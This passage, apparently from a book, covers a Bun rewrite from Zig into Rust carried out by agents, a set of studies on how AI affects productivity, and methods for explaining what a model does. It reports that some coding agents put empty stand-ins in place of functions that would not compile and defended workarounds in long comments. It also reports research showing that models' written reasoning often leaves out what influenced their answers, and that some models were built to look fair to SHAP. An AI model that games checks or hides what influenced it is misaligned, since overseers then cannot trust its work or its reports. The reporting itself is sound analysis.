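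A software project from May 2026 shows how long such a chain can become. Bun is a program that developers use to run and build JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig, and it suffered from crashes and memory leaks. He wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that caused these problems. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this with Claude, a language model from Anthropic.

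Sumner took part in the work he describes. He works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that Anthropic had not yet released. He had expert knowledge of the program and an interest in the project's success.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from Zig into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory and recorded the results in a table. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. He ran about 50 workflows. Each was a loop in which one agent made a change, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning. At peak, about 64 agents ran at once.

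The translated code at first failed to compile, with about 16,000 errors, which a workflow divided among the agents as their next tasks. Failing tests later became tasks in the same way. For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the workflows and read outputs, and when he saw a problem he changed the instructions rather than editing the code directly. Early on, agents disrupted each other's files, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, some agents put empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile, and justified workarounds in long comments. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it.

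He merged the new version on 14 May, after 6,778 commits (recorded sets of changes) that added 1,009,272 lines. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program would have needed about a year, but no such team attempted the work, so there is no measured time to compare with.

### What the engineer could have inspected

Sumner could not have read all the code the port added. If he had reviewed 500 lines an hour for 12 hours a day, he would have covered 66,000 lines in 11 days, about 6.5 per cent of the total. Reading all of it would have taken 168 days. In the busiest hour the agents made 695 commits, or about one every five seconds.

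But Sumner could read the guide, the instructions for each workflow and the three trial files. He could also compare samples of the Rust code with the Zig code, which was easier because he had asked for a close translation, not a redesign. He reports that he read "a lot of the code" side by side and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. He doesn't say how much he read or how he chose it.

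Sumner relied most on Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks and worked for both versions because it is written in TypeScript. He confirmed that the tests were running before he merged the code, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. Without the suite, he would have had to rely much more on the reviewing agents, which were copies of the same model as the agents that wrote the code. Two reviewers that each miss 10 per cent of faults will both miss only 1 per cent if their misses are independent, but could both miss the full 10 per cent if they have the same blind spots. Sumner gives examples of faults the reviewing agents caught but doesn't say how many they missed. He could have estimated this by planting 100 known faults and counting how many got through.

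By July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. One came from a line that looked almost identical in both languages and had an instruction inside a check. In Zig, the program always carried out the instruction, but Rust removes both that kind of check and the instruction inside it from the version that users receive. Comparing the two lines would not have helped a reader who didn't know this.

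Another fault came from a failed hand-off between phases. The port contained a temporary value, with a comment that a later phase would replace it, but that never happened. The temporary value cut the number of long file names the program could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. Reading a random 6.5 per cent of the code would probably have missed the fault, but a search for comments about unfinished work might have found it in minutes.

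Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, searched the installed copy of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including parts of Bun. This is outside evidence that supports Sumner's statement that the tool now runs on the new version, but not his account of how he supervised the work.

A loan desk would be harder to supervise in this way, even with far less text to read. The Rust version had to do what the Zig version did, and tests could usually show whether it did. A bank doesn't have a million checks to show whether a memo treats a farmer fairly. Suppose agents prepare 1,000 files overnight and the manager reads 20 at random. If a planning mistake affects 2 per cent of the files, she has about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one of them. For a 95 per cent chance, she would need to read about 150. She would also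 have to check each memo against the bank statements, because the memo and the agents' checks would be consistent with each other.

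## Do the changed routines produce better outcomes?

A drafting system that saves the loan officer an hour a day may do nothing for the bank or its customers, because a gain in one task can shrink or disappear before it reaches the whole routine, and a gain in the routine can do the same before it reaches the organisation or the market. For the task, the bank can measure how many minutes she spends on a credit memo. For the routine, it can measure how long applicants wait for a decision and how often the decision turns out badly. Results for the organisation or the market include the bank's profits, its staff's pay and the number of farmers in the district who get a loan.

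### Faster drafts and a longer queue

Suppose a referred application takes the officer 100 minutes, including 40 for the memo. If drafting becomes three times as fast, the memo takes about 13 minutes and the application about 73, a saving of about 27 per cent. In general, if a task takes a share s of a job and becomes k times as fast, the job takes (1 − s) + s/k of its former time, which here is 0.6 + 0.4/3, or about 0.73. Even a system that drafted instantly would save 40 per cent at most, because the other 60 minutes would remain. If the officer then spent 25 minutes checking each instant draft against the documents, the saving would fall to 15 per cent.

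Her applicants may not get their decisions any sooner. She sends some files to the second reader at head office, who also serves other branches and can handle an average of ten files a day. When six arrive a day, each spends an average of a quarter of a day there, including the wait. If faster drafting raises arrivals by half, to nine a day, that average quadruples to a full day.

These figures come from the simplest standard model of a queue, in which the average time is 1/(capacity − arrivals), or 1/(10 − 6) and 1/(10 − 9). The model assumes that files arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that one reader takes them in order, with none dropping out. It also assumes that reading times vary randomly, with many short and a few very long (an exponential distribution), and that the reader does not speed up when the pile grows. The result is a long-run average.

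The delay comes from the unevenness, since the reader cannot use idle hours from a quiet day on a busy one. If every file took the same time to read, the average at nine files a day would be 0.55 days. At ten or more a day, the model's queue grows without limit. If twelve arrived each day, the reader would fall behind by about two files a day, or 100 files in fifty working days.

The least realistic assumption is that the reader always works at the same speed. A reader with 100 files waiting may start to skim them, which would shorten the queue but make the decisions worse.

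### Twice the code, and who reviewed it

Researchers have often found large gains in single tasks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a review in which most estimates fall between 15 and 50 per cent. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), one of the best-known studies, covers customer support. Humlum and Vestergaard cite it among experiments where less experienced workers gained the most. A support agent often handles a customer's problem from start to finish, so a faster agent may well mean a faster routine, whereas lending and software development involve more people.

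Software developers submit each set of changes as a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

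The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this rise might have happened without AI. He et al. therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46 per cent at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using the tools, and most of the remaining gain came with continued use.

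The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and people who write more code also accumulate more AI use. Two other methods tried by He and colleagues compare adopters only with developers who had not yet started. These gave average effects of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers argue that such methods understate a gain that grows over time.

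The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median one grew from 35 lines to 61. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The company set no limit on AI spending, and its bill for one tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. The estimated gain was 44 per cent in projects created in 2022 or later, but 12 per cent and not statistically distinguishable from zero in older ones.

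Meanwhile, the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Combining that growth with the shares He and colleagues report gives a rough picture of how review changed, starting from 100 pull requests before the target.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
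| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers made up for much of this shortfall, as their coverage rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

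The queue behaved much as the model would suggest until the company changed what went into it. Among pull requests that received written comments from a person, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the surge and more than 114 at the peak. In 2026 that threshold was still around 73 hours. The threshold for all pull requests peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed this kind of review, so a manager who watched only the overall delay would have wrongly thought the bottleneck had cleared.

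AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to completion than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. They did not go through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code. Both findings suggest that AI-written code takes more of a reviewer's attention.

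He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss outages, code that is hard to maintain and faults that take months to appear. They also depend on somebody noticing a fault, and people were now examining a smaller share of the code.

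### From written code to software that people use

Demirer and colleagues traced the gains into later stages, using Microsoft's internal records of AI use and data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because a match from the same year might have been using AI privately.

With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests. They worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and put out only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

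The gain shrank again when the software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that more new apps appeared in most of them. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them.

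To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that a large supply of code makes up very poorly for a shortage of people to review and release it. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong this limit is:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

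A is the amount of code coming in, H is human effort, and Y is finished output. All three start at 1. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If A doubles and H stays the same, finished output rises by 21 per cent. If A grows tenfold, output rises by 26 per cent, which is close to the maximum however much code comes in. The limit is higher for the loan officer because she can spend the time she saves on her other steps, whereas an hour saved by a developer does not give the reviewer an extra hour.

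The pattern is consistent with a human bottleneck but does not prove one. AI tools may write longer code for the same function, which would inflate the first figure. A team that releases monthly may keep that schedule and put more into each version, so 30 per cent more releases could contain far more than 30 per cent more software. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

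### Danish pay and hours

Pay is an even less direct result of how a task is done. Humlum and Vestergaard used employment records to track Danish workers' monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged their use earned about 9 per cent more than similar non-users who were not encouraged. But they already earned more before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the gap did not widen afterwards. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent. They detected no gain even among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day.

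Total employment and wage bills also changed no differently at employers that encouraged chatbots than at other employers. Early-career employment in the exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not drive the fall.

These results are strong evidence against large early effects on pay. They are much weaker evidence about output, since the data on firms' finances stopped in 2022. A firm could have produced more without raising pay, and most users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. The effect on pay may also have been too small to detect. An earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) estimated average time savings at 3 per cent. If employers passed a third of that on to workers, pay would rise by 1 per cent, which the later version could not rule out.

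One outcome in the records did change. By December 2024, chatbot users were working more hours than non-users in occupations they had recently entered, a difference of about 4 per cent of a full-time job. The earnings of users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. But people often change jobs for better pay, so the chatbots may not have caused the faster growth. The records also end before coding agents came into wide use.

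Surveys of companies are a poor substitute for such records. The August 2026 survey by McKinsey, a consultancy, relies on what firms report about themselves. An executive who says that AI raised profits usually has no comparable firm without AI to check against.

### Redesigning breast screening

At the software company, AI sped up one stage and the people at the next had to adapt. Researchers in Sweden instead redesigned a routine around AI and compared it with the old one in a randomised trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, a breast X-ray. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes the new routine, in which an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also helped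 radiologists detect suspicious areas.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two routines between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

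| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers designed the trial to test whether the new routine was worse by more than 20 per cent, and the upper limit falls just inside that margin. The result is therefore good evidence that the new routine is not much worse. It does not establish that the routine prevents interval cancers, because the difference between the groups, about 82 women with AI and 93 without it, could easily arise by chance.

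The evidence of improvement is stronger for the cancers found at screening. After the first 80,033 women, the rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as not quite statistically significant. The full trial found the larger difference shown in the table, which also accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity. If some of the additional cancers would never have harmed the women, finding them would have raised sensitivity without helping those women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes. Comparing deaths would give more direct evidence but take much longer.

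The panel also reports that the new routine cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. If workload means the number of readings, readings fell from two per woman to about 1.12. The software company's AI gave its reviewers more to read, but the screening AI did not add mammograms, because their number depends on how many women attend, and it removed some of the readings that radiologists had been doing. Hospitals had to treat the additional cancers, but no increase in false alarms offset the saving.

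At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, whereas at the loan desk with referrals nobody looks at 880 of every 1,000 applications. The trial result therefore does not support letting a system decide alone. The trial also cannot separate the effect of using fewer readers from the effect of helping them detect suspicious areas.

Hospitals may not use the same system for long, either. The trial used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* retrospectively compares that version with version 2.1, which gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45 per cent. A hospital that updates the software changes which women get a second reader, so it cannot assume that the trial's figures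 will apply exactly.

### Why large gains can leave small traces

Bottlenecks explain the coding results well. Code piled up at the stage that still depended on people, and the company reduced the backlog by changing the review. Bottlenecks explain the Danish results less fully, because a worker who saves an hour on her own tasks does not always need anyone else's approval to use it.

Firms may also need time to make complementary investments, such as training people and reorganising their work. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, whom Humlum and Vestergaard cite, in 2021 called the resulting pattern a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips and then rises. Suppose the loan desk's staff spend a tenth of the first quarter testing the system and writing guidance, while the system makes their remaining time 5 per cent more productive. Output is then 0.90 × 1.05 of its old level,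 a fall of 5.5 per cent. The bank's figures for that quarter include the hours spent on the guidance but not the guidance's value. A year later, the guidance takes 2 per cent of their time and the system makes the rest 15 per cent more productive, so output is about 13 per cent above the old level.

About 26 per cent of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described involved fitting chatbots into the workplace, which is the kind of investment the J-curve requires. The software developers' slow gains also fit the J-curve, but their tools were improving at the same time. To separate the effect of practice from that of better tools, He and colleagues looked for jumps in output after new models came out. A made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from practice. Supporters of the J-curve can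 also answer any disappointing result by saying that the rise is still to come. To make the claim testable, they need to state in advance which investments should produce gains and by when.

Poor measurement could hide gains or exaggerate them. A bank that only counts decisions will miss the benefit of a clearer refusal letter that saves an applicant a second visit. A company that counts pull requests will record a gain even if the additional code is useless. The Swedish researchers avoided much of this problem by choosing an outcome that mattered to patients and waiting up to two years to measure it.

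The true effects may also be small. A time saving of 3 per cent would not transform a company even if nothing absorbed it. People can misjudge how much time they save, too. He and colleagues cite a field study in which experienced open-source developers worked 19 per cent more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. Those tools are now old, and the software company's results make it hard to believe that the effect on code output is still negligible, but these results do not settle the question for other kinds of work.

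A large bank could test these explanations against each other. Suppose it has forty branches, each with its own second reader. It randomly chooses ten branches to get the drafting system, ten to get an additional second reader, ten to get both and ten to get neither. Each branch now sends six files a day to a reader who can handle ten, and with the drafting system it could send twelve if enough people apply. If the second reader becomes the bottleneck when drafting speeds up, branches with neither change should complete six files a day, and so should those with only the additional reader. Branches with only the drafting system should complete ten, and those with both should complete twelve.

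If drafting saves little time, all four groups should stay close to six. A J-curve would show up as a dip and then a rise over several quarters, with a larger rise at branches that spent more time on training. The bank would also have to record complaints, waiting times and defaults to find out whether the count of files is misleading. Borrowers may take years to default, so the test would have to run much longer than one that only checks whether memos get written faster.

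In a successful trial, the bank's faster branches could lend more without the district's farmers getting more loans in total, if the extra borrowers would otherwise have gone to a rival. To detect this, someone would have to count lending by every bank in the district.

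## What can methods for explaining a model tell a manager?

A bank's scoring model puts one loan applicant's risk of default at 45 per cent, more than twice the average. Software can estimate how much his income and his time in his job each contributed to that figure, or find a change in his details that would have brought it below the bank's limit. How much this helps the manager depends on what made the score hard to understand.

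Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) gives three reasons AI systems are opaque. Companies and governments keep them secret, and most people lack the technical training to read them. Learned models are also so large and work so differently from human reasoning that even an expert with full access struggles to follow them.

Explanation methods mainly address the size and form of learned models. They replace thousands of values with a short account of what the model does. The officer needs less technical knowledge to follow a short account, but still has to know what its numbers mean. The methods help least with secrecy. Many only require running the model on chosen inputs, so a bank can use them without seeing the supplier's code. But the bank cannot use them to find out which past loans the supplier used for training, and the supplier can limit how often the bank runs the model.

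### Dividing up a score

Feature attribution gives each input to a model, or feature, a share of the output. The best-known version uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players who contribute different amounts in different combinations. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treated the features as players and the prediction as the payoff, and called the resulting shares SHAP values.

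Suppose the loan model uses only an applicant's income and time in their current job. The calculation starts from the risk the model would predict on average if it had only some of this information.

| Known about the applicant | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Income | 0.30 |
| Job tenure | 0.25 |
| Income and job tenure | 0.45 |

If income comes first, it raises the risk by 0.10, and tenure then adds 0.15. If tenure comes first, it adds 0.05 and income adds 0.20. The Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all the possible orders, so income receives 0.15 and tenure 0.10. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.25. For n features, the share of feature i is:

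φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, and v is the predicted risk when only the features in a set are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, which is ½ for each set when there are two features. The second bracket is how much adding i to S changes the predicted risk. Because 20 features form over a million sets, software usually estimates the values.

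Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up the effects of features, only this one meets three conditions: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing feature receives nothing, and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. These conditions determine how to divide the rise once the four risks in the table are known, but not how to calculate those risks.

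The model needs a figure for tenure to produce a score, so the software has to fill one in when it considers income alone. An interventional method uses the tenures of applicants in general, while an observational method uses those of applicants with similar incomes. The choice of method can change the explanation of the same score. For example, suppose a model ignores tenure and predicts a risk of 0.30 for low earners and 0.10 for high earners, who are equally common. Suppose also that 80 per cent of people new to their jobs have low incomes. For a low earner in a new job, the interventional method attributes 0.10 to income and nothing to tenure. The observational method attributes 0.07 to income and 0.03 to tenure, because people new to their jobs are more likely to have low incomes.

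Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the interventional and observational methods suit different purposes. They trained a model to predict default using records from LendingClub, a site where people lent to each other. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each method, then set the highest-ranked features to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, so that method is the better choice for a bank that wants to know what its model responds to. The observational method was better at recovering the genes behind a simulated drug response, where the researchers wanted to learn about the data.

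The dispute continues, partly because the interventional method tests the model on unlikely people, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. For this reason, some researchers prefer the observational method for managing risk, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which also cites an earlier count of four different "Shapley values" in use. A manager who receives a SHAP chart from a supplier therefore needs to ask how the software filled in the missing values.

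A dishonest supplier could also exploit unlikely test cases to hide how a model behaves. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated illegally on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones that a common SHAP method generates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

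### What the shares leave out

An attribution of 0.15 to income measures how much income contributed to the model's score, not whether low income causes default. The model may have learned from a period when a local mill closed and left its workers with both low incomes and debts they could not pay. A higher income would lower such an applicant's predicted risk of default, whether or not it made him more likely to repay.

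The attribution also does not show whether the model is right. The shares would still add up to 0.45 if only 10 per cent of such applicants defaulted. If a clerk mistakenly entered half the applicant's income, income might get a large share, but the attribution would not show that the figure was wrong.

The attribution also doesn't show whether the cut-off is sensible. With a cut-off of 0.40 the bank refuses this applicant, and with a cut-off of 0.50 it lends to him. The shares are the same in both cases, so they don't reflect the committee's choice of cut-off, which decided the result.

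Kumar and colleagues add that a large Shapley value does not show whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature. In their example, the score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x is a feature with an average of 0. An applicant with x = 1 has the highest possible score and a Shapley value of 2. Raising x would lower her score, although she might take the positive value to mean that it would help.

Rankings of features can be unstable when the features are correlated. If income and savings rise and fall together, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, shows that no method can then rank every feature, stay true to each model and give a stable order all at once. So the main reason given for refusals could change from income to savings after the January retraining even if the bank's lending hardly changed.

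*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for fairly flexible models, including neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The proof doesn't show that this usually happens. The paper recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then, in many cases, simply running the model repeatedly to find out.

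An example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) helps to show why. Its loan model gives these chances of approval.

| | Bad credit | Good credit |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0% | 18% |
| Men | 4.5% | 90% |

If credit and gender are independent and each group is half of the applicants, the average chance of getting a loan is about 28 per cent. For a woman with bad credit, the Shapley calculation attributes about 17 points of the gap between her chance and this average to her credit and 11 to her gender. A manager who reviewed only her refusal might conclude that credit was the main problem. Running the model on all four combinations of credit and gender shows that a woman with good credit is one-fifth as likely to get a loan as a man with good credit.

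### The change that would have reversed a refusal

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have produced a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have received it on £45,000. The software searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision while holding all the other inputs constant. It doesn't need to show anyone the model's internal workings.

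Changing a system's inputs gives a more direct answer than an attribution about what caused a decision, within narrow limits. As *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) points out, anyone who can change the inputs can observe directly whether the decision changes. The bank can therefore establish that a higher income figure would have caused an approval, but it can't establish this way whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

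"Smallest" also needs a definition, because there is no natural way to compare a change in pounds of income with a change in years in a job. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, since they may be unable to make the smallest change.

Suppose a simple model approves a loan for anyone whose income in thousands of pounds, plus two points for each year in their current job, reaches 40. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 34. The bank refuses her and explains that she would have got the loan with £6,000 more income or three more years in the job. Following this explanation, she moves to a job that pays £36,000. Her years in the job reset to zero, so she scores 36 and the bank refuses her again. If she had stayed and received a rise of £2,000 each year, she would have scored 42 after two years.

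This example adapts one from Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. They argue that counterfactual explanations often assume that each input corresponds to an action and that people can change one input without affecting the others. Counterfactual explanations also assume the model stays the same. If the supplier retrains it every January, advice that takes two years to follow may be out of date before the applicant reapplies.

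Barocas and colleagues contrast counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that American credit law requires lenders to give applicants they refuse. Official guidance suggests that lenders could identify these reasons by looking for the factors on which an applicant falls furthest below the average. For someone who has just moved to the district, that might be length of residence, even though a small rise in income would have secured the loan. The lender may also state the factor without explaining how it counted against her. A principal reason can show her what the lender held against her, but she may need a counterfactual to learn what to change. With either kind of explanation, the lender chooses what to tell her, which gives it considerable power over what she does next.

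### Simpler models

Another approach is to imitate the complicated model with one people can read, called a surrogate. LIME builds a surrogate for a single case. It creates many variations of the applicant's file and runs the scoring model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the variations closest to the real file the most influence. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and SHAP both produce explanations of this additive form, and that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values if the variations are weighted in the right way.

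A bank can also build a surrogate for the whole model, such as a short decision tree fitted to the scores of 1,000 past applicants. The manager can then read a page of rules, but these are the surrogate's rules, and the scoring model may decide differently. If the tree reaches the same decision as the model in 940 of the 1,000 cases, but 40 of the 60 disagreements concern the desk's 50 farmers, it matches the model for only ten farmers. A manager who used the tree to find out how the model treats farmers would be badly misled, so she needs the rate of agreement for each group she cares about.

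Managers don't need a surrogate to explain a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short scorecard. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. If a model adds two percentage points of risk for each missed payment, and the average applicant has missed one, then an applicant who has missed four gets six points more than average from missed payments. When the features of such a model are independent, those six points are also the Shapley value for missed payments.

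Most officers could not follow a scorecard with 300 entries. A simple model may also predict less accurately than a complex one, but the bank can measure the difference by testing both on past loans that it did not use to build either model. Researchers disagree about whether organisations should have to use interpretable models for important decisions. Even a readable scorecard does not show whether its weights suit this year's applicants or whether the bank should be predicting default at all.

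### Reasons that a language model writes

When the officer asks why a credit memo recommends refusal, the generative system that drafted it can write an explanation. The explanation may be clear and plausible, but the system produces it in the same way as any other text, and it may not describe what led to the recommendation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what led to the model's output. They also ask whether chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps that many models write out before they answer, is faithful.

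A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the model changes its answer to match, the hint evidently had an effect, and researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, though both models are now old.

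Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models that their developers had released for anyone to run. In 41,832 runs, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, the hints changed the answer 10,276 times. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of these cases, depending on the model. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did. When the hint was that the user favoured an answer, the rate was only 53.9 per cent, which matters if an officer tells the drafting system what she expects before it writes.

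Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A bank that keeps only the finished memo could therefore lose much of the evidence about what influenced it. A keyword search is a crude measure, since a text can mention a hint without indicating that the hint made a difference. Young reports elsewhere that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the findings that written reasoning often omits an influence and that models differ greatly.

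Other tests do not depend on hints in the question. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into models' reasoning, such as one about avoiding a mention of Lincoln, and this reliably changed the answers. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted reasoning in 35.3 per cent of cases when it was plausible and 5.1 per cent when it was extreme. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in replies to ordinary questions. For instance, a model might answer yes when asked whether X is larger than Y, answer yes again when asked whether Y is larger than X, and give a different argument each time. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better, though not perfectly. An officer could try this by asking whether the first of two applicants is the greater risk and then, in a fresh session, whether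 the second is.

Such explanations can still help predict a model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict how the first will respond to a related case, such as a patient with one detail changed. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and they contained useful information that an outside observer could not have supplied. These results are compatible with the hint tests, because an explanation can leave out one influence and still describe the others correctly. If explanations raised the share of correct predictions from 70 to 80 per cent, they would help a manager anticipate the drafting system's behaviour, but the manager still could not rely on a single explanation to settle a complaint.

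Written reasoning can also alert a manager to a problem even if it is incomplete. For example, an agent's log might include a plan to leave out a farmer's contract with a mill because the memo is too long. Seeing that plan would give the manager good reason to check the memo, but not seeing one would be much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. AI developers report limits to what they can learn by monitoring a model's stated reasoning.

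Researchers are trying to make models' written reasoning more faithful, for example by training models so that their answers depend more on that reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that each approach improves a particular measure of faithfulness, and that the gains may not carry over to other measures. A manager therefore can't tell much from a supplier's claim that its system's explanations are now "more faithful" unless the supplier names the test it used.

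Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Some train a small program, called a probe, to detect information in that activity. Young cites work of this kind on whether a model's internal state indicates that its answer is correct when its written reasoning does not. Internal activity is hard to interpret, partly because models can store many concepts in overlapping patterns, so a single internal value may have no single meaning.

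In May 2026, Anthropic announced a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. The title of a later critique, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), distinguishes identifying a concept from explaining an output, which matters for loan decisions. If such a tool produced the words "seasonal income" while the system was drafting a refusal, the concept might have been present without affecting the recommendation. To find out, researchers would have to alter that internal activity and see whether the recommendation changed. This research may help developers find faults, but it does not yet give a loan manager a dependable explanation of why a particular memo came out as it did.

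### Matching the method to the question

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 people who designed AI products and developed a list of questions that users might ask. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) matches nine categories of these questions to explanation techniques. For example, it suggests SHAP or LIME for "why" questions and counterfactuals for questions about how to get a different prediction. It also includes questions about a model's accuracy and training data, which require test results and documents. The guide covers systems that give people predictions or recommendations, so it is less useful for an agent that closes applications overnight.

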